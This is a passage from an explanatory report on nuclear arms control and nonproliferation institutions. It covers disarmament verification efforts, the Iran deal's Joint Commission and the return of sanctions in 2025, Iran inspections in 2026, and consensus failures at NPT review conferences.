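The NSG is unlikely to settle the dispute. For an ordinary reactor sale, its guidelines require comprehensive safeguards, which Saudi Arabia already has, but not an Additional Protocol. Since 2011 they have had a stricter rule for enrichment and reprocessing technology, which suppliers should normally sell only to NPT parties with an Additional Protocol in force, although the rule allows for a regional inspection system in the meantime. The rule applies to sales, so it would not stop Saudi Arabia from developing enrichment technology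 itself.

The United States has asked for stricter commitments in the Middle East before. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. The agreement also lets the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the region a better deal.

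## Why does no international body verify nuclear disarmament?

No international body is responsible for checking whether the nuclear-weapon states are disarming. Article VI of the NPT commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith, so it sets no reductions that an inspector could measure. When Washington and Moscow agreed on cuts, each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases.

No international body verifies nuclear disarmament partly because it is hard to prove that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing how it works. But the most serious attempt at an international system came close to solving a limited version of that problem, and ended in 2002 mainly because the governments involved lost interest.

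### What New START inspectors counted

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered. The inspectors then counted the covered objects. If the hosts said one of them was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

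The treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads. A warhead removed from a missile and put into storage no longer counted. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) notes that past treaties had no reliable method for verifying dismantlement and dealt with missiles and bombers instead.

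The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia refused to admit American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Nothing has replaced New START. Two days after it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started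 'Yesterday'*). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Each side can still use satellites to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile.

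### How to check a warhead without learning its design

Chalmers (2015), in *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a guide from the London research centre VERTIC, describes three steps in verifying that a state has dismantled a weapon:

1. Inspectors confirm that the object is a nuclear weapon.
2. They follow it through storage and transport, using tags and seals, so that nobody can swap it for a fake.
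3. They confirm that workers have separated the nuclear core from the high explosive around it.

The first step causes the most trouble because a warhead's radiation can reveal what it is made of, how much material it contains and how the parts fit together. The owner wants to keep this information secret from rivals. Article I of the NPT also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states make a bomb, so the owner cannot lawfully show such data to inspectors from most of the world.

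Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, keeps the data sealed inside and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". The test can use attributes, which are agreed, unclassified properties that the object must have. In a joint project between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts chose attributes for plutonium. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes them in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

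Suppose a sealed container holds 4 kilograms of plutonium. The figures are invented, but the method is the one those experts chose. A gamma-ray detector first confirms that plutonium is present. It then measures 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of almost 16 to 1. The agreed minimum is 10 to 1, which weapons plutonium meets and ordinary reactor plutonium does not.

A second detector helps measure the mass of the plutonium. Plutonium-240 atoms often split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the detector counts neutrons that arrive in bunches. If it finds 240 grams of plutonium-240, and this is 6 per cent of the plutonium, the container must hold 240 ÷ 0.06 = 4,000 grams in total. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the container passes. The inspector learns that the container holds at least 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not the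 exact amount or isotope ratio.

A plain lump of weapons plutonium would also pass this test, so a state could submit spare material and keep its warheads. A template test is harder to fool because it compares each object with a warhead known to be genuine, but inspectors first need a genuine one. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence will have put real warheads on them. Both sides would then have to guard the template, since a fake one would let every matching fake pass.

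Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The owner worries that it might leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it might have been rigged to pass anything. In the joint project, each country was to build the instruments for its own sites and certify that they leaked nothing. The IAEA would test them with samples that should pass and samples that should fail. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) called this authentication work the agency's most challenging task.

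Researchers have since looked for designs that need less trust. In the 2019 experiment, a filter of extra material in the neutron beam disguised the object's composition before the detector recorded anything. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built from simple analogue parts that counts neutrons only at a few chosen energies. Such parts should be easier for both sides to examine than a computer, but the device is still a proof of concept.

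### South Africa's dismantled weapons

The IAEA has checked the dismantling of one complete nuclear arsenal, South Africa's, but only after the weapons were gone. According to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993), South Africa had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh when its president ordered their dismantling in February 1990. By September 1991 workers had melted down all the highly enriched uranium. South Africa had joined the NPT that July as a state without nuclear weapons. It revealed the programme only on 24 March 1993, the day after it finished destroying most of the classified documents.

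The inspectors therefore compared the records of the state arms company, which built most of the weapons, with those of the atomic energy corporation, which supplied the uranium. They also went through thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much uranium it could have produced. An apparent discrepancy shrank to within normal uncertainty, and the team concluded that all the weapons uranium had come back and was under safeguards.

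The team visited the former weapons sites and matched the serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books. Inspectors also watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. The dismantling records for the deliverable weapons were only brief handwritten lists, and there were none for the first device, which South Africa had kept for a possible demonstration test.

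This was good evidence that South Africa had disarmed, but it is less useful as a guide to checking a country that keeps part of its arsenal. By the time inspectors arrived, the uranium was no longer in the shape of weapon parts, so measuring it did not reveal a weapon design. South Africa had also given up nuclear weapons, accepted ordinary NPT safeguards and let the team visit every site it asked to see. Even so, the agency needed outside help. Chalmers notes that only one member of the original team, an American, had weapons expertise, and that two experts from a Russian weapons laboratory joined later.

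### The Trilateral Initiative

The joint project of the 1990s, the Trilateral Initiative, dealt with states that were keeping their weapons. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted a way for the two countries to put surplus weapons material under permanent inspection, which existing agreements did not allow for. In 1993 the United States had placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards, but it could withdraw the material at any time. Under the new system, each government would choose what to submit but could not withdraw it afterward.

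The negotiators considered four levels of ambition:

| Level | What the IAEA would check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only material that no longer contains secrets |
| 2 | Material in secret forms, without confirming that it comes from warheads |
| 3 | Warheads or their parts, identified by model |
| 4 | The removal of warheads from missiles and bombers, and every step after that |

They chose the second option. The first needed no new system, but converting weapon parts into forms without secrets could take decades, so the second had a practical advantage. The third would have required templates and exposed more secrets.

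In 2002 the final report said the group had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from verifying such material. But the tested method was for plutonium, and inspectors would not have known whether any particular item came from a warhead. A year earlier, Shea had written that significant work remained before both sides could accept the first measuring system.

The project ended for political reasons before anyone could test the technology. According to Shea, the two governments were close to agreeing on a model agreement in November 2001. But President George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament steps from the 2000 NPT review conference, which included completing the Initiative, and President Vladimir Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. The parties declared the work a success and left each country to sign its own agreement with the IAEA,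 but neither country did so.

### Exercises and expert groups

Later efforts have produced more research but no inspectorate. In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying together how a state without nuclear weapons could take part in verification. They held an exercise in 2010 on giving inspectors limited access to secret sites, and built a prototype information barrier. Chalmers reports that the two countries showed such access was possible without breaching security, but that the participants thought the technology still needed major development.

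The United States launched a larger project, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in 2015. By 2018 it involved 25 countries (Stanton Foundation, 2018). It studies declarations, arms reductions and monitoring technology, but no state has agreed to let it inspect anything.

Diplomats have also worked on the subject at the UN, where a group of 25 experts met in 2022 and 2023. The group included members from all five nuclear-weapon states, as well as India and Pakistan. Its report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023), contains a working definition of disarmament verification and recommends further discussion. The result was modest, probably because the group had to decide everything by consensus.

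They also discussed a standing group of scientists and technical experts, similar to the seismologists who spent years preparing a monitoring network before governments agreed on the CTBT. The UN General Assembly's *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), adopted that December by 164 votes to 1 with 1 abstention, asked states for their views on setting up such a group. If the parallel holds, technical preparation could save time once governments want an agreement. But the seismologists could test their network on real earthquakes and explosions, while warhead experts mostly have to work with stand-ins for real warheads.

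### The unnamed authority in the ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states negotiated at the UN in 2017, provides for a verifier but does not name one. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can eliminate its weapons programme before joining and then cooperate with a "competent international authority" that checks the result. Or it can join while still armed, take its weapons out of operation at once and negotiate a binding plan for their destruction with the authority. In 2022 the parties set a ten-year deadline for the destruction, with a possible extension of up to five years.

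The treaty requires its parties to designate the authority or authorities. If they have not done so when a nuclear-armed state joins, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting. The treaty assigns the IAEA to apply safeguards to civil nuclear material, but leaves open whether it should also verify the elimination of weapons.

Postponing the choice let the negotiators finish the treaty without knowing which country would disarm first or what inspectors would need to see. It also means nobody has had to build up staff or equipment. In a later paper for the treaty's parties, Shea lists the information verification would require, including estimates of all the weapons material each country has ever produced and the identification number and history of every warhead. Collecting this would take years, so it would be risky to put off preparing until a country joins.

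No international body is about to start verifying nuclear disarmament. The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and verification was one of its subjects. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

### Is the obstacle technical or political?

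Technology does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the nuclear-weapon states have not accepted permanent international checks even where verification is easy. Surplus plutonium that no longer has the shape of a weapon part reveals few secrets, and inspectors can measure it much as they measure civil material. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium each, but they left the IAEA's role to later talks, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. New START inspections were simpler still, and they did not survive the collapse in relations either.

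This suggests that political unwillingness explains most of the gap, but not all the reluctance is about disarmament itself. Some governments might agree to cuts and still not want outsiders to watch. Chalmers mentions the fear of setting a precedent and the worry that asking for an outside inspector would look like distrust of the other side. The United States and Russia also have a good reason to prefer each other's inspectors, because both already know how to build advanced warheads and a leak between them would not give the bomb to a new country.

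Technical problems would matter much more if countries tried to eliminate their arsenals. An error of 1 per cent in the accounts for 100 tonnes of plutonium is one tonne, enough for 125 to 200 simple bombs at 5 to 8 kilograms each. While both sides keep thousands of warheads, an error of that size might be tolerable. The Trilateral Initiative's working group used 1 per cent of the monitored stock as a rough guide to how much cheating could matter strategically. In a world with no declared weapons, a hidden tonne could decide a war. Better information barriers would not help much to find it, because they only test the objects that a state presents.

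### The IAEA or a new body?

People who want an international verifier disagree about whether to extend the IAEA's work or create a separate organization. In *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, Rockwood and Shea (2015) propose that the agency verify any weapons material a nuclear-armed state submits, including material in secret form and material from states outside the NPT. The IAEA's Statute already provides the legal basis, because it lets the agency apply safeguards to any arrangement whose parties ask for them.

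The IAEA would still need weapons experts, whom it could hardly find outside the nuclear-armed states. It normally replaces most of its staff after a few years, so it struggles to keep such people. It could borrow experts from governments, but other members might doubt their independence. Funding would also be difficult, because if all members paid, countries without nuclear weapons would share the cost of dismantling other countries' arsenals. Voluntary contributions would avoid that, but they might stop.

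A new body could have rules written specifically for verifying disarmament. SIPRI (2012) proposed a new body for a different task, verifying a ban on producing material for bombs. States have discussed such a ban for decades without negotiating a treaty. SIPRI argued that the IAEA's mandate and habits, which developed around states without nuclear weapons, would hinder its work in nuclear-armed states. A separate organization could also give the disarming states a larger say in who inspects and what inspectors may see. This would probably make them more willing to join, but might leave everyone else less convinced by the results.

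Extending the IAEA's role looks like the better choice for material that has left the weapons programmes, because the agency already knows how to count and guard it. The case is weaker for warheads, because most of the agency's inspectors could not lawfully see the evidence. But if separate inspectors handled the warheads, they would have to pass sealed containers to the IAEA with enough information for it to trust what was inside, and some of that information would be secret.

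## What did the bodies created for the Iran nuclear deal do, and what became of them?

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), created a commission and several working groups for tasks that no standing nuclear body performed. These bodies had little left to do after the United States withdrew in 2018. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after three European governments used the deal's last procedure.

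### What the standing bodies could not offer

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium, imposed sanctions in December 2006 and tightened them three times by 2010, but Iran kept enriching.

The governments that negotiated with Iran wanted limits that the NPT does not impose. An ordinary safeguards agreement lets a country enrich as much uranium as it likes, provided inspectors can account for it. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it also capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.

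The IAEA could check such limits, but it had no authority to decide whether Iran might test a new type of centrifuge. Iran would also need to import nuclear equipment, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does not rule on individual sales. The Security Council could lift its sanctions, but under its normal rules Russia or China could veto reimposing them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and reprinted its text. The resolution was to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and it declared that the arrangements set no precedent for any other country.

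### The Joint Commission and its working groups

The Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union, whose foreign policy chief coordinated the work. According to EEAS's *Annex IV*, it was to meet every three months and keep its discussions confidential. Each member had one vote.

Most decisions required consensus, so any other member could refuse when Iran asked to build a prototype of a new centrifuge, export enrichment technology or acquire large hot cells (shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material). But consensus would also have let Iran block inspections of its own territory, so disputes over access required only five votes. The United States, the European Union and the three European states together had five.

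**The Procurement Working Group** reviewed sales to Iran of goods on the NSG's two lists. All seven countries, including Iran, took part in its decisions, and the European Union only coordinated. An exporting government sent its proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to the group. Members had 20 working days to answer, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. If nobody objected, the Joint Commission recommended approval, and the sale could go ahead unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. If a member objected, two members could take the case to the full Joint Commission. The Commission decided by consensus, so a single member that kept objecting could stop a sale.

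**The Arak working group** dealt with an unfinished reactor whose original design was well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The other governments were to help Iran redesign it so it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation. Iran remained the owner and project manager, and the Joint Commission had to approve the final design.

Another working group heard complaints from Iran that a sanction was still preventing the promised relief. It had 30 working days to look for a solution but no power to impose one.

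The IAEA belonged to none of these bodies, though it sometimes observed procurement meetings. It established the facts, and governments made the decisions.

| Subject | The IAEA's part | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment limits | Counted centrifuges and measured uranium | Joint Commission, on requests for permission and complaints |
| Suspicious sites | Asked for access and made the visit | Joint Commission, if Iran and the IAEA could not agree |
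| Imports | Could visit places where Iran used specifically nuclear goods | Procurement Working Group, Joint Commission and Security Council |
| Arak reactor | Monitored construction | Joint Commission, on the design |
| UN sanctions | Reported when Iran had taken its first steps | Security Council |

Exporting governments had the right to check how Iran used dual-use goods, so responsibility for following up a sale depended on which list the item was on.

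The IAEA also had powers under the deal that it lacks in most countries. Its inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day and monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol as well. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps, and the old UN sanctions ended.

### How a disputed inspection would have worked

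Suppose the IAEA suspects secret nuclear work in a warehouse that Iran has never declared. It must first tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation, and this stage has no deadline. If the agency is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask in writing to visit, which starts a 24-day clock. In the table, the IAEA makes that request on 1 March.

| Deadline | Days since request | What happens | Who decides |
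|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 14 | Iran admits the inspectors or agrees with the IAEA on another way to settle the matter | Iran and the IAEA |
| 22 March | 21 | If they have not agreed, the Joint Commission's members consult and advise on what Iran must do | Joint Commission, by consensus or five votes |
| 25 March | 24 | Iran carries out that advice | Iran |

Iran could have emptied a building in the 24 days allowed for resolving a dispute over access. Traces of uranium are hard to remove completely, but inspectors might have found little in a workshop that had made only non-nuclear parts for a bomb. Ordinary safeguards, however, set no comparable deadline. North Korea, for example, never admitted inspectors to the sites it had closed to them in 1993. The 24-day limit also did not affect the IAEA's other rights, including access at much shorter notice under the Additional Protocol.

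### Sanctions that returned by default

If Iran still refused, any other member could start the deal's dispute procedure. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle the complaint. Foreign ministers, a three-person advisory board or both could then consider it for another 15 days, though the board's opinion was not binding. The Joint Commission then had up to five more days, after which a government that was still dissatisfied could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or both.

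The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution failed, the provisions of six earlier resolutions applied again. Diplomats called this "snapback". A veto would bring the sanctions back, so neither Russia nor China could use one to protect Iran.

In the example, if every stage took the full time allowed, sanctions would return on 29 May, 89 days after the IAEA asked to visit the warehouse.

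Iran could use the same procedure to complain about another government, but it had little to gain from taking a complaint to the final stage, because the Security Council would still vote on whether to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. Iran's only real remedy was to stop observing the deal's limits.

### Fifty-two requests

Vanessa Frazier, Malta's ambassador to the UN, oversaw the resolution for the Security Council as its "facilitator". Frazier (2024), in *Letter dated 16 December 2024 from the Security Council Facilitator*, reported the following results for the procurement channel since January 2016:

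| Outcome | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37 | 71% |
| Not approved | 5 | 10% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 19% |
| Total | 52 | 100% |

Five countries, including some outside the deal, had submitted proposals. Proposals took an average of 50 calendar days, close to the limit of about eight weeks for a sale to which nobody objected, so the channel was slow but broadly kept to its timetable.

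The group handled far fewer proposals after the United States withdrew from the deal. A report to the UN Security Council (2017) recorded ten proposals from three countries under review in the half-year to June 2017. The equivalent report to the UN Security Council (2018) recorded thirteen a year later, also from three countries. In the next half-year the group received only five new proposals, all from one country, and in late 2020 it reviewed three. Exporters probably feared that the United States would punish them for trading with Iran, even when the UN had approved the sale.

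The working group nevertheless kept meeting. *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (Sekeris, 2025) passed on the group's last half-yearly report before the sanctions returned. The group had met five times in six months, for a total of 99 meetings, and had no proposals to review.

Some nuclear trade continued, because exporters only had to notify the Council of certain sales for light-water reactors, the type at Iran's Bushehr power station. In *Letter dated 23 June 2025 from the Security Council Facilitator*, Frazier's successor, Žbogar (2025), counted eight such notifications in the previous six months and none for the redesign of the Arak reactor. Iran had disabled the original reactor core in 2016, but the new reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

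### From the American withdrawal to the return of sanctions

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. It called this a lawful response to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits.

Britain, France and Germany invoked the dispute procedure in January 2020, but the participants disagreed about whether it had begun. According to Frazier's (2023) *Letter dated 14 December 2023 from the Security Council Facilitator*, the three governments maintained that they had exhausted it. Russia replied that it had never started because of procedural gaps. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions on its own, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most Security Council members rejected the argument,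 and the attempt failed.

Iran stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and later had the IAEA remove the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA could no longer follow Iran's production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It warned that even if Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could not reconstruct the missing record and would have to establish a new baseline.

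By then the Joint Commission had lost most of its purpose. It did not meet in the second half of 2023, the second half of 2024 or the first half of 2025, according to the facilitators' reports for those periods. By 17 May 2025, according to Žbogar's report, Iran had an estimated 9,247.6 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than forty times the deal's limit. This included 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent.

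On 28 August 2025, two months after Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the three European governments notified the Security Council. They had threatened to do so for months, and the resolution was due to expire in October. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also received four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

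Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, drawing on a difference between the deal and the Council's resolution. The deal required a complaining government to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure before the Council voted. The resolution required only a notification from a participant that believed another had significantly failed to keep its commitments. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argued that the two documents had to be read together and that sanctions could return only if both sets of conditions were met.

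Neither document named a court or official to decide whether a notification was valid. The Europeans and the United States regard the restored sanctions as binding on every UN member, while Russia and China say they have no legal force.

### What inspectors could see in late 2026

Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections could resume. Iran declared the agreement void after the sanctions returned, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. Inspectors did return to many of the undamaged sites, as the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board on 19 November 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

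On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were among the places hit in the new war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

By mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes one inspection, at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, and says Bushehr is the only facility inspected "since last June". If Grossi's earlier statement was accurate, "last June" cannot mean June 2025.

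Iran's highly enriched uranium has been a greater concern than a reactor like Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. Inspectors have been unable to verify roughly 440 kilograms of it since the 2025 strikes, though the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency and Western governments believe that most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

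On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The agency planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran says it intends to resume meeting its safeguards obligations but cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also worries about leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The IAEA has suggested a gradual return. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

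The IAEA's right to inspect now rests on Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which predates the deal and remains in force. Since November 2025 the Board has also asked Grossi to report on the restored Security Council resolutions, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency therefore kept a role in Iran after the deal's own bodies stopped working.

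### Bad design or a broken agreement?

The deal's bodies mostly failed because they depended on an agreement between Iran and the United States. The procurement channel handled its requests roughly on time, and the Council restored the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, as the procedure's designers had intended. But Iran had accepted the limits mainly for economic relief, and neither a commission nor a permanent organization could have made the United States keep providing it.

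Some features of the deal's design made its collapse worse. The strongest penalty could be imposed only on Iran, so when the United States left, Iran had no effective remedy except to break the limits. A more even-handed procedure might have given Iran a reason to stay within them, but Western governments would probably not have accepted one. The expiry date also pressured the Europeans to restore the sanctions in September 2025, just as the IAEA was negotiating its inspectors' return.

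The lack of an arbiter is easier to blame on the drafters, who could have named someone to decide whether a complaint had gone through the proper steps. A ruling might not have changed what any government wanted, but it would have made it harder for both sides to claim that the law supported them.

A permanent body can lose access too, as the IAEA has since June 2025, but the agency still has a legal claim to inspect, trained staff and its records from before the strikes. The deal's Joint Commission had no inspectors of its own and lost its function when the deal ended, much as the consortium created for the 1994 agreement with North Korea did. The IAEA says it can resume work at short notice if Iran and the United States reach a new agreement, but governments would have to decide again who approves sales and settles disputes.

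## How do states move nuclear disputes from one forum to another?

The governments that wanted to censure Iran won a majority vote on the IAEA's Board in June 2025. In May 2026 they tried to have the NPT review conference criticize Iran, but Iran's objection alone could stop them there. In September they went back to the Board, which reported Iran to the Security Council.

Governments often take a dispute to the institution whose rules or membership suit them, a practice known as forum shifting. Nuclear exporters did this in 1975, when they met outside the NPT to agree on rules that France would accept. The IAEA's Board can act by simple majority, whereas the NPT review conference works by consensus, which in effect gives every party a veto, according to the Indian think tank IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and a resolution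 needs a majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions. The losing side can ignore the resolution, however, because it is only a recommendation.

### What the review conferences have agreed on

The table gives the result of every review conference so far. It draws mainly on UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* and a history by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

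| Year | Agreed text? | What allowed or blocked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | The president wrote most of it, and delegations attached reservations |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially the lack of a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | The text openly recorded the disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban again |
| 1995 | Decisions, but no review of the past five years | A bargain over the treaty's duration |
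| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen disarmament steps in ambiguous wording |
| 2005 | No | Whether earlier promises on disarmament and the Middle East still counted |
| 2010 | Yes, but only on future action | A 64-point plan, including a conference on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for that conference |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had seized |
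| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph on Iran |

The 1995 conference, unlike the others, had the power to extend the NPT. The treaty had an initial life of 25 years, after which its parties had to extend it, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Article X let a majority of the parties decide, so no single government could block the decision. The United States, the European Union and their allies lobbied for an indefinite extension, and most parties came to support it. Many non-aligned countries had been urged to hold out for shorter periods, since each renewal would have been a chance to demand disarmament in return.

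Supporters of the extension could have won a vote, but they wanted nobody to vote against it, so they made concessions. The parties agreed on principles and objectives, which included completing a test ban by 1996, and on more thorough reviews of the treaty. Late in the talks, the Arab states complained that they were losing their leverage over Israel, which is nuclear-armed and has never joined the NPT. Russia, Britain and the United States then sponsored a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The conference adopted the whole package without a vote.

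Diplomats described the exchange as "permanence with accountability". The permanence was legally binding immediately, but the accountability depended on later conferences, where the governments that were supposed to be held accountable could block any text about their conduct.

The 2000 conference used this arrangement to good effect. The United States and Egypt agreed early on to discuss the Middle East in a separate subsidiary body, and the five nuclear-weapon states set aside their disputes in a joint statement. The parties then agreed on thirteen practical steps, including early entry into force of the CTBT and the principle that disarmament should be irreversible. UNIDIR considers this the only conference to reach full consensus on both a review of the past and a plan for the future. It also notes that critics at the time said vague wording had hidden deep differences.

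At the 2005 conference, several nuclear-weapon states disowned the steps. Delegates spent much of their time arguing about the agenda, including whether it should mention earlier promises, and did not agree on a substantive text. In 2010 the parties reached agreement again by seeking consensus on less. They negotiated an action plan, and the president issued the review of the previous five years as his own reflections.

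### Why the 2026 conference failed

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early and repeatedly cut it, from 13 pages to 8, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). In the last round he dropped one paragraph on North Korea and another on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected to them. The five nuclear-weapon states accused one another of endangering the treaty but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The draft lost its references to a successor to New START and to a no-first-use policy, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

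The main remaining dispute was over a sentence that said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that Viet had removed earlier language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision. Elbahtimy (2026), who edits the NPT Briefing Book and watched the final day, explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this spared both governments from having to block the draft in public.

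The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately, and Japan supported the proposal. The parties had saved part of a package this way in 1995 and 2010. Under the final draft, the nuclear-weapon states would have discussed their national reports with the other parties during the next review cycle, though only in a "private plenary". China's delegate objected to picking one part out of a package. Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

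The dispute over Iran was enough to block the text, but weak support for the draft may also have contributed to the failure. Elbahtimy reports that by the last day many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the diluted draft passed. A text with stronger support might have put more pressure on the two governments to give way. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But the Middle East resolution was part of the deal that extended the treaty, so the Arab states have a strong claim to keep that region on the agenda.

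The United States lost little on Iran, because the Board's finding of non-compliance still stood. The countries that wanted disarmament commitments lost more, because they have no equivalent of the Board to turn to and the next review conference is not until 2031.

### From Geneva to New York with a finished treaty

Changing forums can get a text past a government that is blocking it, but the text still needs the consent of any government that must take part for it to work. Australia's rescue of the CTBT in 1996 illustrates both points.

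The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by consensus, so India could block it there. India wanted the nuclear-weapon states to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also objected to a rule, which Britain, China and Russia had insisted on, that the treaty could not enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, had ratified it. In August 1996 India blocked the Conference from adopting the text or forwarding it to the General Assembly.

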